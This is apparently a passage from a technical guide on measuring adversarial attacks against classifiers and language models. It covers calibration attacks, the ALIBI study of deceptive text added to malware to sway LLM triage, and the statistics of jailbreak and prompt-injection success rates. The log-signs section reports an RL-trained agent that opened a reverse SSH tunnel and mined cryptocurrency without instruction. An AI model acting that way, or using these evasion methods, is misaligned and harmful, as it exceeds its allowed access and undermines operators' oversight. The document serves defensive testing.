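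The term "calibration attack" comes from a broader study of the idea, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*. The black-box version starts from an existing attack that tries random changes to an image. It keeps a change only if confidence moves in the wanted direction and the label stays the same. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 88.1% throughout:

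| Attack | Aim | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | Lower all confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | Raise all confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Random confidence | Move each image to a random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower confidence in right answers, raise it in wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |

The underconfidence attack needed a median of about 43 queries per image. Raising confidence did much less harm to calibration, because a classifier that is right 88% of the time can't be very overconfident on average. The same attack would do more harm on a less accurate classifier. Only the last attack in the table requires the attacker to know which answers are wrong.

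Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For images that started at about 90% confidence, the attacker needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten.

Obadinma and colleagues call a perturbation limit of 0.05 low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 steps out of 255, more than the standard limit of 8 for small images like these. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that tiny changes can distort confidence. Its attack uses the model's gradients to reduce the probability of the true class without changing the predicted label. With changes of at most 2 steps, it raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.70% to 47.23%.

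Training the model to resist ordinary attacks helped, but it left the model with a calibration error of 9.03% even without an attack. The most damaging of the four attacks raised this error to 13.54%. Another attack, which raised confidence in the model's chosen label, reduced the error to 0.91%, probably because the model had been underconfident. A tester who looked only for a rise in calibration error would have missed this attack, but the paired change in confidence would have revealed it.

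The usual ways of correcting confidence offer little protection. Obadinma and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the CIFAR-100 classifier, which reduced its ECE to 0.034 without an attack, but the ECE was 0.643 under the maximum miscalibration attack. Their own defence, which raises low confidence scores, kept the ECE to 0.218 under the same attack. This defence relies on the classifier being accurate, and would presumably also raise its confidence in wrong predictions when an attack changes the labels.

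### Calibration attacks on graph networks

Some models classify the points of a network, such as bank accounts joined by transactions. An attacker can add or remove these connections, but can't change them by a tiny amount as they could a pixel. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes why someone might do this without changing a label. A fraudster whose account has a fraud score of 99% could make a few transactions that lower the score to 60%. The model would still label the account as fraudulent, but the bank might no longer block it automatically.

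The underconfidence attack for images works badly on these models because it narrows the gap between the two most likely classes. A single added connection can then swap them, which changes the label and ends the attack. Dang and colleagues instead move all the probabilities towards equal values. They also avoid connections that seem likely to change the label, try to restore the label if it changes, and explore several sequences of changes at once. The attacker knows the model's gradients but can change only connections that involve the target.

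Their attack succeeded on all 100 targets and reduced confidence by an average of 0.364. Changing connections at random also succeeded on all 100, with an average reduction of 0.237. The size of the reduction therefore distinguishes these two attacks better than the success rate does. An adapted version of an older gradient attack succeeded on 76 targets, with an average reduction of 0.285. If that average covers only the successes, the average over all 100 targets is about 0.217, which is smaller than the reduction from random changes.

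The effect on calibration was smaller than for images. On PubMed, a network of scientific papers, a model corrected by temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.055 without an attack and 0.135 under the full underconfidence attack.

Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to calibration attacks. For underconfidence attacks, this follows from the definition of ECE. If an attacker could push every confidence down to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the ECE would be the accuracy minus 1/K. But their formula for overconfidence attacks also rises with accuracy, which can't be right for ECE as defined above. A model that is always right and always certain has an ECE of zero, but their formula gives (K − 1)/K. When every confidence is 1, the ECE equals the error rate, so it is lower for more accurate models.

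### Certified calibration

The calibration error measured under an attack is a lower bound on the worst possible error, since a better attack might produce a larger one. Emde and colleagues try to find an upper bound using randomised smoothing, the voting method that can be used to prove that no small change to an image will alter its label. Earlier researchers had extended the method to calculate a range within which the confidence for each image must stay.

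These ranges determine the worst possible Brier score. The labels can't change, so the worst case puts every right answer at the bottom of its range and every wrong answer at the top. If the proof shows that no confidence in the ten-answer example can move by more than 0.1, the right answers fall to 0.5 and 0.8 in the worst case and the wrong ones rise to 0.7 and 1.0. No attack within the certified limit can therefore raise the Brier score from 0.205 to more than 0.289.

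The worst ECE is harder to find, because a small change in confidence can move an answer into another bin, where it affects a different average. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, choosing a bin and a confidence for every answer, and solve it approximately. The solver may miss the worst combination, so its result isn't a guarantee, unlike the Brier bound.

For CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, the approximate worst-case ECE was 10.9% when the attacker could make changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.05, and 56.4% when the limit was 1.0. Further training on calibration attacks reduced the ECE at the larger limit to 47.1%, but it helped very little at the smaller limit or on ImageNet. These figures cover only images whose labels the method could certify. At the larger limit, the models' certified accuracy was 35% to 38%, so the ECE leaves out many of the images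 that are easiest to attack.

### Confidence in language models

A language model can provide several kinds of confidence, and an attack may change one without changing the others.

Token probabilities are a language model's closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and uses softmax to give every possible next token a probability. If the model must answer "malicious" or "benign", the tester can compare the probabilities of those two words. This works less well for longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers have low probabilities even when they are right, and the same answer in other words has a separate probability. If the model reasons before answering, the reasoning may already have determined the verdict, so the final word has a probability near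 1 however doubtful the reasoning was. Some companies don't give users access to these probabilities.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, either as a number or in words such as "fairly certain". A tester can get it from any model, but because it is part of the generated text, anything that influences the answer, including text planted by an attacker, can also influence the stated confidence. Numbers are easier to compare than words, so the tester should ask for a number in a fixed format.

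To measure agreement, the tester asks the same question several times and counts how often the model gives the same answer. If seven of ten runs produce "malicious", the agreement is 0.7. This requires more queries and a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. Agreement also measures only consistency, and a misleading document can make the model give the same wrong answer every time.

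Suppose a model labels a file malicious with a stated confidence of 0.95, but gives that verdict in only six of ten runs. If an attack lowers this to two of ten, and the stated confidence in those two is still 0.95, a tester who records only stated confidence for unchanged verdicts will see no effect. The tester should therefore choose a measure before the test and use it both with and without the attack, never comparing a token probability in one condition with a stated number in the other. Calibration applies to all of these measures if the answers can be checked and the confidence is a number.

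### The ALIBI study

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that help security teams sort suspicious files, and measured the models' stated confidence. Software extracts text and other data from a file, and the model uses them to give a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation. The attack adds text to a malicious program without changing what the program does. The added text, which contains no instructions to the model, falsely presents the program as part of a security product, for which monitoring the keyboard or taking screenshots would be normal.

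The verdicts, in order of seriousness, are "benign", "unknown", "suspicious" and "malicious". Strict success means that a file's verdict goes from "malicious" to "benign". Soft success includes any change from "malicious" to a less serious verdict, since a security team may look at a merely suspicious file later or not at all. Choi and colleagues started with 50 malicious Windows programs and used the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro called malicious without the attack:

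| Model | Strict success | Soft success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 31 of 35 (88.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 (71.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 (42.9%) |

Judged by strict success alone, the attack would appear to have had no effect on two of the models. The two measures can even rank attacks differently. On Gemini, added text that presented the program as an academic sample had 40.0% strict success and 68.6% soft success, while added text that described authorised security testing had 51.4% strict success and 60.0% soft success.

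The soft rates for GPT and Claude are probably too high, because the study relies on Gemini's verdicts to count all 35 files as initially malicious. GPT called nine files suspicious both with and without the attack. If these are among the 35, as the study's design implies, they count as successful attacks even though GPT's verdicts never changed. That leaves at most 16 real downgrades among at most 26 files that GPT had called malicious, or 62% rather than 71%. Comparing each model with its own baseline would avoid this problem. A second run without the attack would also help, since some verdicts may change by chance.

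Choi and colleagues then compared the stated confidence with and without the attack for files whose verdict stayed the same. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits small samples because it doesn't assume that the changes are normally distributed. The test takes the difference for each file, drops the zeros and ranks the rest by size. It compares the total rank of the decreases with that of the increases. If the attack had no effect, the two totals should be similar.

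GPT's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on ten files that it called malicious both times (p = 0.001) and by 0.068 on the nine it called suspicious both times (p = 0.010). Claude's confidence fell by 0.019 on 20 files that it still called malicious (p = 0.021), while Gemini's stayed the same on the four it still called malicious. The exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below about 0.002 for ten files, so the 0.001 may come from a one-sided test, but the result is significant either way.

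These drops are real but small. A fall of 0.019 would matter only to a system with a cut-off just below the usual confidence. The test also leaves out every file whose verdict changed, which is where the attack worked best, so the average drop in the remaining files doesn't measure the attack's overall effect. Including the excluded files would create a different problem, because 0.9 confidence in "suspicious" and 0.9 confidence in "malicious" don't measure the same thing. The best solution is to report both the number of changed verdicts and the confidence change in the remaining files, as the study does.

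### Low confidence as an alarm

Operators could treat low-confidence inputs as possible attacks and send them to a person. Some evidence supports this. In the phishing case in the NIST catalogue, for example, researchers found adversarial samples among those the detector had marked as uncertain. Confidence is also useful for finding ordinary mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876 for confidence across 16 combinations of image classifier and dataset. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

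Whether the alarm detects an attack depends largely on where the attacker stops. As an attack moves the robin's scores from (4.0, 1.0, 0.0) towards (1.0, 5.0, 0.0), confidence falls to about a half when "sparrow" overtakes "robin", then rises to 0.98. An alarm for confidence below 0.7 would detect an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed, but miss one that continued until confidence reached 0.98.

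Many attacks continue after the classifier's prediction is already wrong. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 classifiers with a standard ten-step gradient method that changed each pixel by at most 2/255. Using confidence to distinguish clean images from attacked ones gave an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. The attacked images usually had higher confidence, so a detector that flags low confidence would have flagged mostly clean images.

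ALIBI shows the same failure in a language model, Gemini, which gave its wrong "benign" verdicts with high confidence. Asking Gemini again would not have helped much either. In two runs of the attack on the same 35 files, it called 30 and then 29 of them benign, so it made the same error twice on at least 24 files.

An attacker can also trigger low-confidence alerts on purpose. On a set of German traffic signs, the underconfidence attack by Obadinma and colleagues lowered a classifier's average confidence from 0.980 to 0.591, while its accuracy remained at 97.2%. If the operator sent every image with confidence below 0.7 to human reviewers, they would receive a large number of images, nearly all of them correctly labelled. Raising the threshold to catch more attacks would send them even more images, while lowering it would let more attacks through.

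A fall in average confidence across many inputs is easier to notice than a single uncertain answer and would probably have revealed this attack. It would be a poor indicator of the attack in the ten-answer example, where the average fell only from 0.75 to 0.69.

Another option is to check whether an answer stays the same after small, harmless changes to the input. Kalita and Singh rotated each image by two degrees, blurred it slightly and made four other mild changes, then measured how much the label and confidence moved. Attacked images were less stable, so the check separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. On clean data, however, it was worse than confidence at finding mistakes, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by searching for perturbations that still worked after the rotation and blurring, though far fewer of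 those attacks succeeded.

Low confidence is useful for finding ordinary errors and careless attacks, but operators shouldn't treat high confidence as evidence that an input is safe. Before relying on an alarm based on low confidence, testers should try it against one attack that aims for confident wrong answers and another that lowers confidence in right ones.

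## Sampling error and fair comparison

The 1,000 images in the running example are a sample of all the images the classifier might have to label. Another 1,000 would give a slightly different robust accuracy, even with the same classifier and attack. Every measured rate has this sampling error, but testers often don't report how large it could be. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics.

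### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If a tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true rate. For a measured rate p̂ from n inputs, the textbook interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

This works well for large samples and middling rates, but it breaks down when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. With zero successes, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester were certain that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data whose true rates they knew. With 100 test items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

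(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is consistent with the measured rate at that confidence level, so it never goes below 0% or above 100%.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 598 of 1,000 images right under attack | 56.8% to 62.8% | 56.7% to 62.8% |
| 2 of 40 bicycles right under attack | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
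| 3 of 5 attacks successful | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 0 of 72 attacks successful | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.1% |

The two methods agree on the full set of images, but only the Wilson interval makes sense for the other three results. The Clopper–Pearson interval is another option, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

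These intervals don't account for the judge's errors. In an earlier example, a judge counted 140 successes in 1,000 attempts when there were only 50. The Wilson interval for 140 of 1,000 is 12.0% to 16.3%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. More attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Good agreement between the judge and people doesn't remove the problem. In Arawjo's simulations of tests on raw judge scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

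### Zero successes

When an attack fails in all n attempts, the rule of three gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n on its true success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Anthropic's test of auto mode recorded no successes in 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But each scenario's ten runs repeat the same attack. If those ten runs always have the same result, the test has only 72 independent results, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

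The truth could lie between these extremes. If each scenario has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, the effective sample size is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, which gives a bound of 2.3%. But the correlation can't be estimated from a test with no successes, because every run had the same result, so the 4% bound is safer to quote. It applies to the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed, and the success rate per run can't exceed that share, whatever the correlation.

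Both bounds assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample from some larger collection of attacks, and they apply only to that collection. The attack that later worked against auto mode in three of five runs was of a different kind, so it doesn't contradict even the 0.4% bound.

The rule can also mislead when attempts are not independent. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The rule gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.05% per email. But one participant sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if each person's emails were variations on one idea, a bound of 0.15% per person would be a better figure.

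The assistant at first processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that the assistant read each email in a fresh context. After about 500 emails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An attacker who sends one email to an ordinary inbox would probably face a less suspicious assistant, so neither bound applies to that attacker.

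### Comparing two systems on the same inputs

Suppose the assessor retrains the example classifier to resist attacks. Under the same attack, the new version labels 630 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 598 for the original. If these results came from two separate sets of 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.1 to 7.5 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

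The assessor used the same images for both versions, however, and can compare the results image by image:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 560 | 38 | 598 |
| Original wrong | 70 | 332 | 402 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 108 images on which the two versions disagree. If the versions were equally robust, each would be equally likely to do better on any of these images. The new version did better on 70 and worse on 38. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The paired 95% interval for the difference is 1.2 to 5.2 points, less than half as wide as the unpaired one. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, pairing helps because some inputs are hard for both systems, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

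Small differences in attack success can be due to chance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares its own attack method with an existing one on 80 scenarios. The new method succeeded on six and the old one on two. In the case most favourable to the new method, its six successes include the old method's two, so the methods differ on four scenarios and the new one wins all four. If the methods were equally effective, four such differences would all favour the same method 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). The higher success count is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

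McNemar's test can't compare systems that always give the same result. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used it to compare two versions of the same 100 attack prompts. On GPT-4o mini, one attack's success rate fell from 54% to 1% between versions. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same attack had a 0% success rate with both versions, so there were no disagreements to test. This doesn't show that the two versions are equally effective, since a stronger attack might reveal a difference. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of defences. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so every defence added to the model appeared to work.

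Some inputs may not produce a result for every system being compared. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare the safety of several models, some of which had content filters that blocked requests. When it excluded the effect of the filters, only 637 of 1,377 prompts had answers from every model. A comparison on those 637 is fair to the models, but it provides little information about the requests that the filters blocked.

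Testing many pairs of systems also increases the chance of finding a false difference. The agent competition described earlier involved 13 models, which form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally vulnerable and the tester treated any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference, about four pairs would appear to differ by chance. The tester should either choose a few comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

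The paired table can be useful even when the difference is obvious, because it shows how much two checks overlap, which their separate rates cannot. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission request. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people rejected six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

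### Near-duplicate attacks

A thousand attacks may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Suppose a tester tries 50 tricks, each in 20 different wordings, and 10% of the attacks succeed. If all 1,000 results were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. If results for different wordings of the same trick have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 95 and the margin of error is about 6 points.

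The tester can deal with this by treating each trick, rather than each wording, as one unit. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) does the equivalent for face images. A morphing attack blends photographs of two people so that both can use the same identity document. The study has 120 attack pairs from 40 people and estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample of 40 people, keeping each person's three pairs together.

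In one comparison, the best detection prompt caught every attack that another prompt caught, plus 15 more (p = 0.00006). These 15 attacks involved 13 people. Counting people instead of attacks gives p = 0.0002, so the clustering of attacks by person made little difference. If the 15 attacks had involved only five people, p would have been 0.06.

Correcting for clusters is harder when there are few of them. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment still gave intervals too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

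Near-duplicate attacks also affect what a test measures. If 900 of 1,000 attacks use one trick, the success rate mostly measures resistance to that trick. A developer can then raise the system's score by fixing that weakness and no others.

The same problem can affect attempts to make agents safer, because developers often train them on attacks that worked. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported a study in which a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

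The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three attacks it had not seen. At worst, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 of 40. They attribute this at least partly to tools that find one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and keep reusing it. Both tools had checks meant to ensure variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

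The explanation is plausible, but 40 tasks are too few to establish it. The p-value depends on how many tasks both models failed. McNemar's test gives p = 0.008 if the 11 tasks were all among the 19, and p = 0.20 if none were. The same pattern appeared in three of four setups, but at least three of four would favour the smaller collection 31% of the time by chance.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts working attacks by technique and rewards an attack tool for finding new ones. After training with PIPETTE, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. If these rates cover AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the gain was three tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The result does suggest that the training did not greatly harm the model's usefulness.

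Other evidence suggests that variety matters. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which developers added attacks built mostly on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, lists diversity as a goal for this reason. According to *AutoPI*, that attacking model still settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

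Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting the success rate together with technique coverage, the share of known attack techniques that succeeded at least once. Their list divides prompt injections into six classes and 34 techniques by how the attacker constructs the text.

One search can have a higher success rate than another but lower coverage. In reported results from a testing system called ASPIRE, a search that reused what had worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that explored more widely had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. Coverage also depends on the list of techniques, which can't include one that nobody has thought of.

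### When two success rates are comparable

Even a very precise difference between two success rates may not show that one system is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons fail for reasons that a larger sample would not fix. Their argument has three premises:

1. A success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity. The measured rate describes one set of attacks, but a claim that a system is "safer" is about attacks in general. The quantity behind the claim is the probability of success for a stated set of attacker goals, a stated definition of success and stated conditions, such as the number of attempts.
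2. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate.
3. Each rate must validly measure its quantity. The test prompts have to represent the attacker's goals, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success.

So a higher measured rate supports a claim about safety or attack strength only if the second and third conditions hold.

Their main example for the second premise is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreaks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. One, called GCG, adds a calculated string of characters to the request. The other, Generation Exploitation, changes only the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The reported success rates were 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation.

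For GCG, the researchers generated one answer per request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, then used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392. The two rates therefore estimate different quantities:

- GCG: the probability that a single answer is a success
- Generation Exploitation: roughly, the probability that at least one of 392 answers is a success

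A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but comparing 0.31 with 0.89 doesn't establish that. GCG produced 500 strings for each request while searching for the best one, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of them for a fairer comparison.

One experiment tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. Two Llama 2 models answered each of the same 100 requests 49 times under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest levels of randomness, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with randomness.

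These results are compatible because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% for both one answer and the best of 49. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate is still 20% for one answer but almost 100% for the best of 49.

The same effect makes repeating an unmodified request a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 of the unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at high randomness, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

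The 0.83 should be treated with some caution because the two studies used different judges, and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 answers. If a judge had a 3.5% chance of wrongly accepting each failed answer, independently of the others, the measured rate would be 0.83 even if no attack worked. The jailbreak rates have the same weakness, since they also count the best of many attempts. The models are also old, so the 0.83 is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the result shows that a jailbreak with a high success rate over 50 attempts may add little or nothing to simple repetition.

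Newer tests still produce rates that can't be compared directly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. Comparing the first figure with another model's result at the maximum budget could rank the two models in the wrong order.

Comparisons between topics have a similar problem. If a model answers more forbidden requests about adult content than about crime, the adult-content requests may have been milder. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets came from real users' requests, because the rates would then describe what happens in actual use.

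The third premise can fail even when both systems face identical attacks, because a judge may make different errors on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so which model appeared safer depended on the judge.

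Using the same procedure to test two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If one model was trained on the test attacks, for example, the results would overstate its safety. A fair comparison can also use different procedures. Testing for harmful speech in English and French requires different prompts for each language but the same definition of harm.

### When one example is enough

This argument doesn't apply to all red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, because red teaming often isn't meant to measure anything. A company may only want to know whether an attacker can steal a customer's data, and one verified success answers that question. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to tests whose rates people might compare. Their argument still applies when a company says that its model is safer than a rival's because attacks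 succeed less often, since that is a claim about measured quantities.

The evidence a tester needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An attacker can make this agent leak a password | One verified success |
| The developer was wrong to say that no attack works | One verified success within the stated threat model |
| No attack within the threat model works | A proof; failed attacks are not enough |
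| Fewer than 4% of scenarios like these are vulnerable | A rate from a representative sample, with an upper bound |
| The defence reduces successful attacks by half | Rates with and without the defence, on the same attacks |
| System A is safer than system B | Rates that estimate the same quantity, with the judge's errors checked on both systems |

A single successful attack can justify an urgent repair if the damage would be severe, even when nobody knows how often the attack works. A company deciding which of several weaknesses to fix first usually also needs to know how often attackers could exploit each one.

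A red team's count of successful attacks cannot replace a success rate. A team that found 30 flaws last year and 10 this year may have had fewer people, less time or a different way of counting duplicates this year. To show that the system improved, a company could run last year's attacks on the new version and give testers the same amount of time as before to look for new attacks.

When an attack appears to succeed, someone should read the answer or inspect the environment to confirm that the judge was right. A baseline run should also show that the failure doesn't happen without the attack. If the system's outputs are random, the tester should save the full record of the successful run, because the attack may not work again.

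## Signs of attack in logs and system behaviour

The operator of a running system usually has to infer an attack from telemetry, and most signs of attack there have other possible explanations. Testers know when they launch an attack, but they need the same records to find out whether an operator could have noticed it.

### What a sign can establish

An indicator of compromise is an observable trace suggesting that someone has attacked or tampered with a system or one of its parts. The term comes from network security, where typical examples are malicious files and the addresses of servers that attackers use. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), a guide from the internet standards body IETF, notes that a connection to such a server may indicate a problem but doesn't prove one, because the server may also be doing legitimate work for an owner who doesn't know that attackers have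 taken it over.

Proof of harm requires evidence of a result, such as a stolen file that reached the attacker. Evidence of an attempt is weaker because it does not show that the attack worked. A symptom, such as a fall in accuracy, may not involve an attacker. It could come from a faulty update or from drift, which is a gradual change in the inputs a system receives.

A known malicious model file is a strong indicator of compromise. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, lists four such files from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. But finding one on a company's servers doesn't show whether it did any damage. Some model formats can run code when loaded, so the company should check whether anyone loaded the file and what the machine connected to afterwards.

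A suspicious prompt that the model refused is evidence of an attempt. The investigator should still check that the agent took no action before it refused, and that the same person didn't later send another version that worked.

An underconfidence attack can cause a sudden fall in confidence, but so can a dirty camera lens. To narrow down the cause, the operator can rerun a fixed set of clean images whose earlier scores are on file. If confidence has fallen on those too, the model or its software has changed, through an update or tampering. If it hasn't, the change is in the new inputs, and the operator should check whether they come from one camera or one account.

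An unexplained tool call can do harm even when there is no attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an agent called ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code.

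In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that can let an outside computer reach a machine behind a firewall. It also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the team concluded that this behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning. The logs therefore showed harm without an adversarial attack. In a similar case, an investigator should also read the files and web pages that the agent opened, because a prompt injection could leave much the same trace.

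### Where signs appear

The clearest signs of attack in model files come from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file almost always changes the hash. A company can compare a file's hash with those of known malicious files, but comparing it with the hash the publisher recorded is often more useful. This reveals changes to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, even when the attack is new. It also flags harmless changes, such as converting the file to another format. The hashes will still match if the published file already contained a backdoor. To check for that, the company needs provenance records, which show where the training data came from and who changed the data or the model.

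CoSAI's sample procedure for detecting poisoned data scans a training set for odd labels and shifts in distribution. Its example settings treat any item with an anomaly score above 0.85 as suspicious, and a person then reviews the scores to judge whether poisoning is likely. A few well-disguised poisoned examples might score too low for anyone to review them.

An operator can check inputs for known attack phrases, hidden text and bursts of near-identical queries. Black-box attacks on classifiers produce such bursts because they try many small changes to one image. Human attackers do the same with text, as the email challenge showed. A program retrying a failed request can also produce a burst, but it usually sends the same query each time instead of changing it slightly as an attacker does.

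Attackers can hide a burst of requests by spreading it over many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the exchanges to improve their own models. The average of about 670 exchanges per account might not look unusual for a single account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to make detection harder. The prompts still differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. An operator can see such a pattern only by comparing requests across accounts.

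A system prompt leaked in an output is a fairly clear sign of attack. The operator can put a unique random string in the system prompt and search every answer for it, although an attacker could ask for a summary that leaves the string out. Changes in the mix of answers are harder to interpret. If a classifier that normally labels 5% of images "truck" suddenly labels 15% that way, someone may be triggering a backdoor, or the camera may now face a busier road. A rise in refusals could come from more failed attacks or from an update that made the model stricter, and a fall could mean that a jailbreak is working. Refusal rates are a poor guide for agents, which rarely refused explicitly in the *INFUSE* tests. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also recommends watching for sudden increases in user reports.

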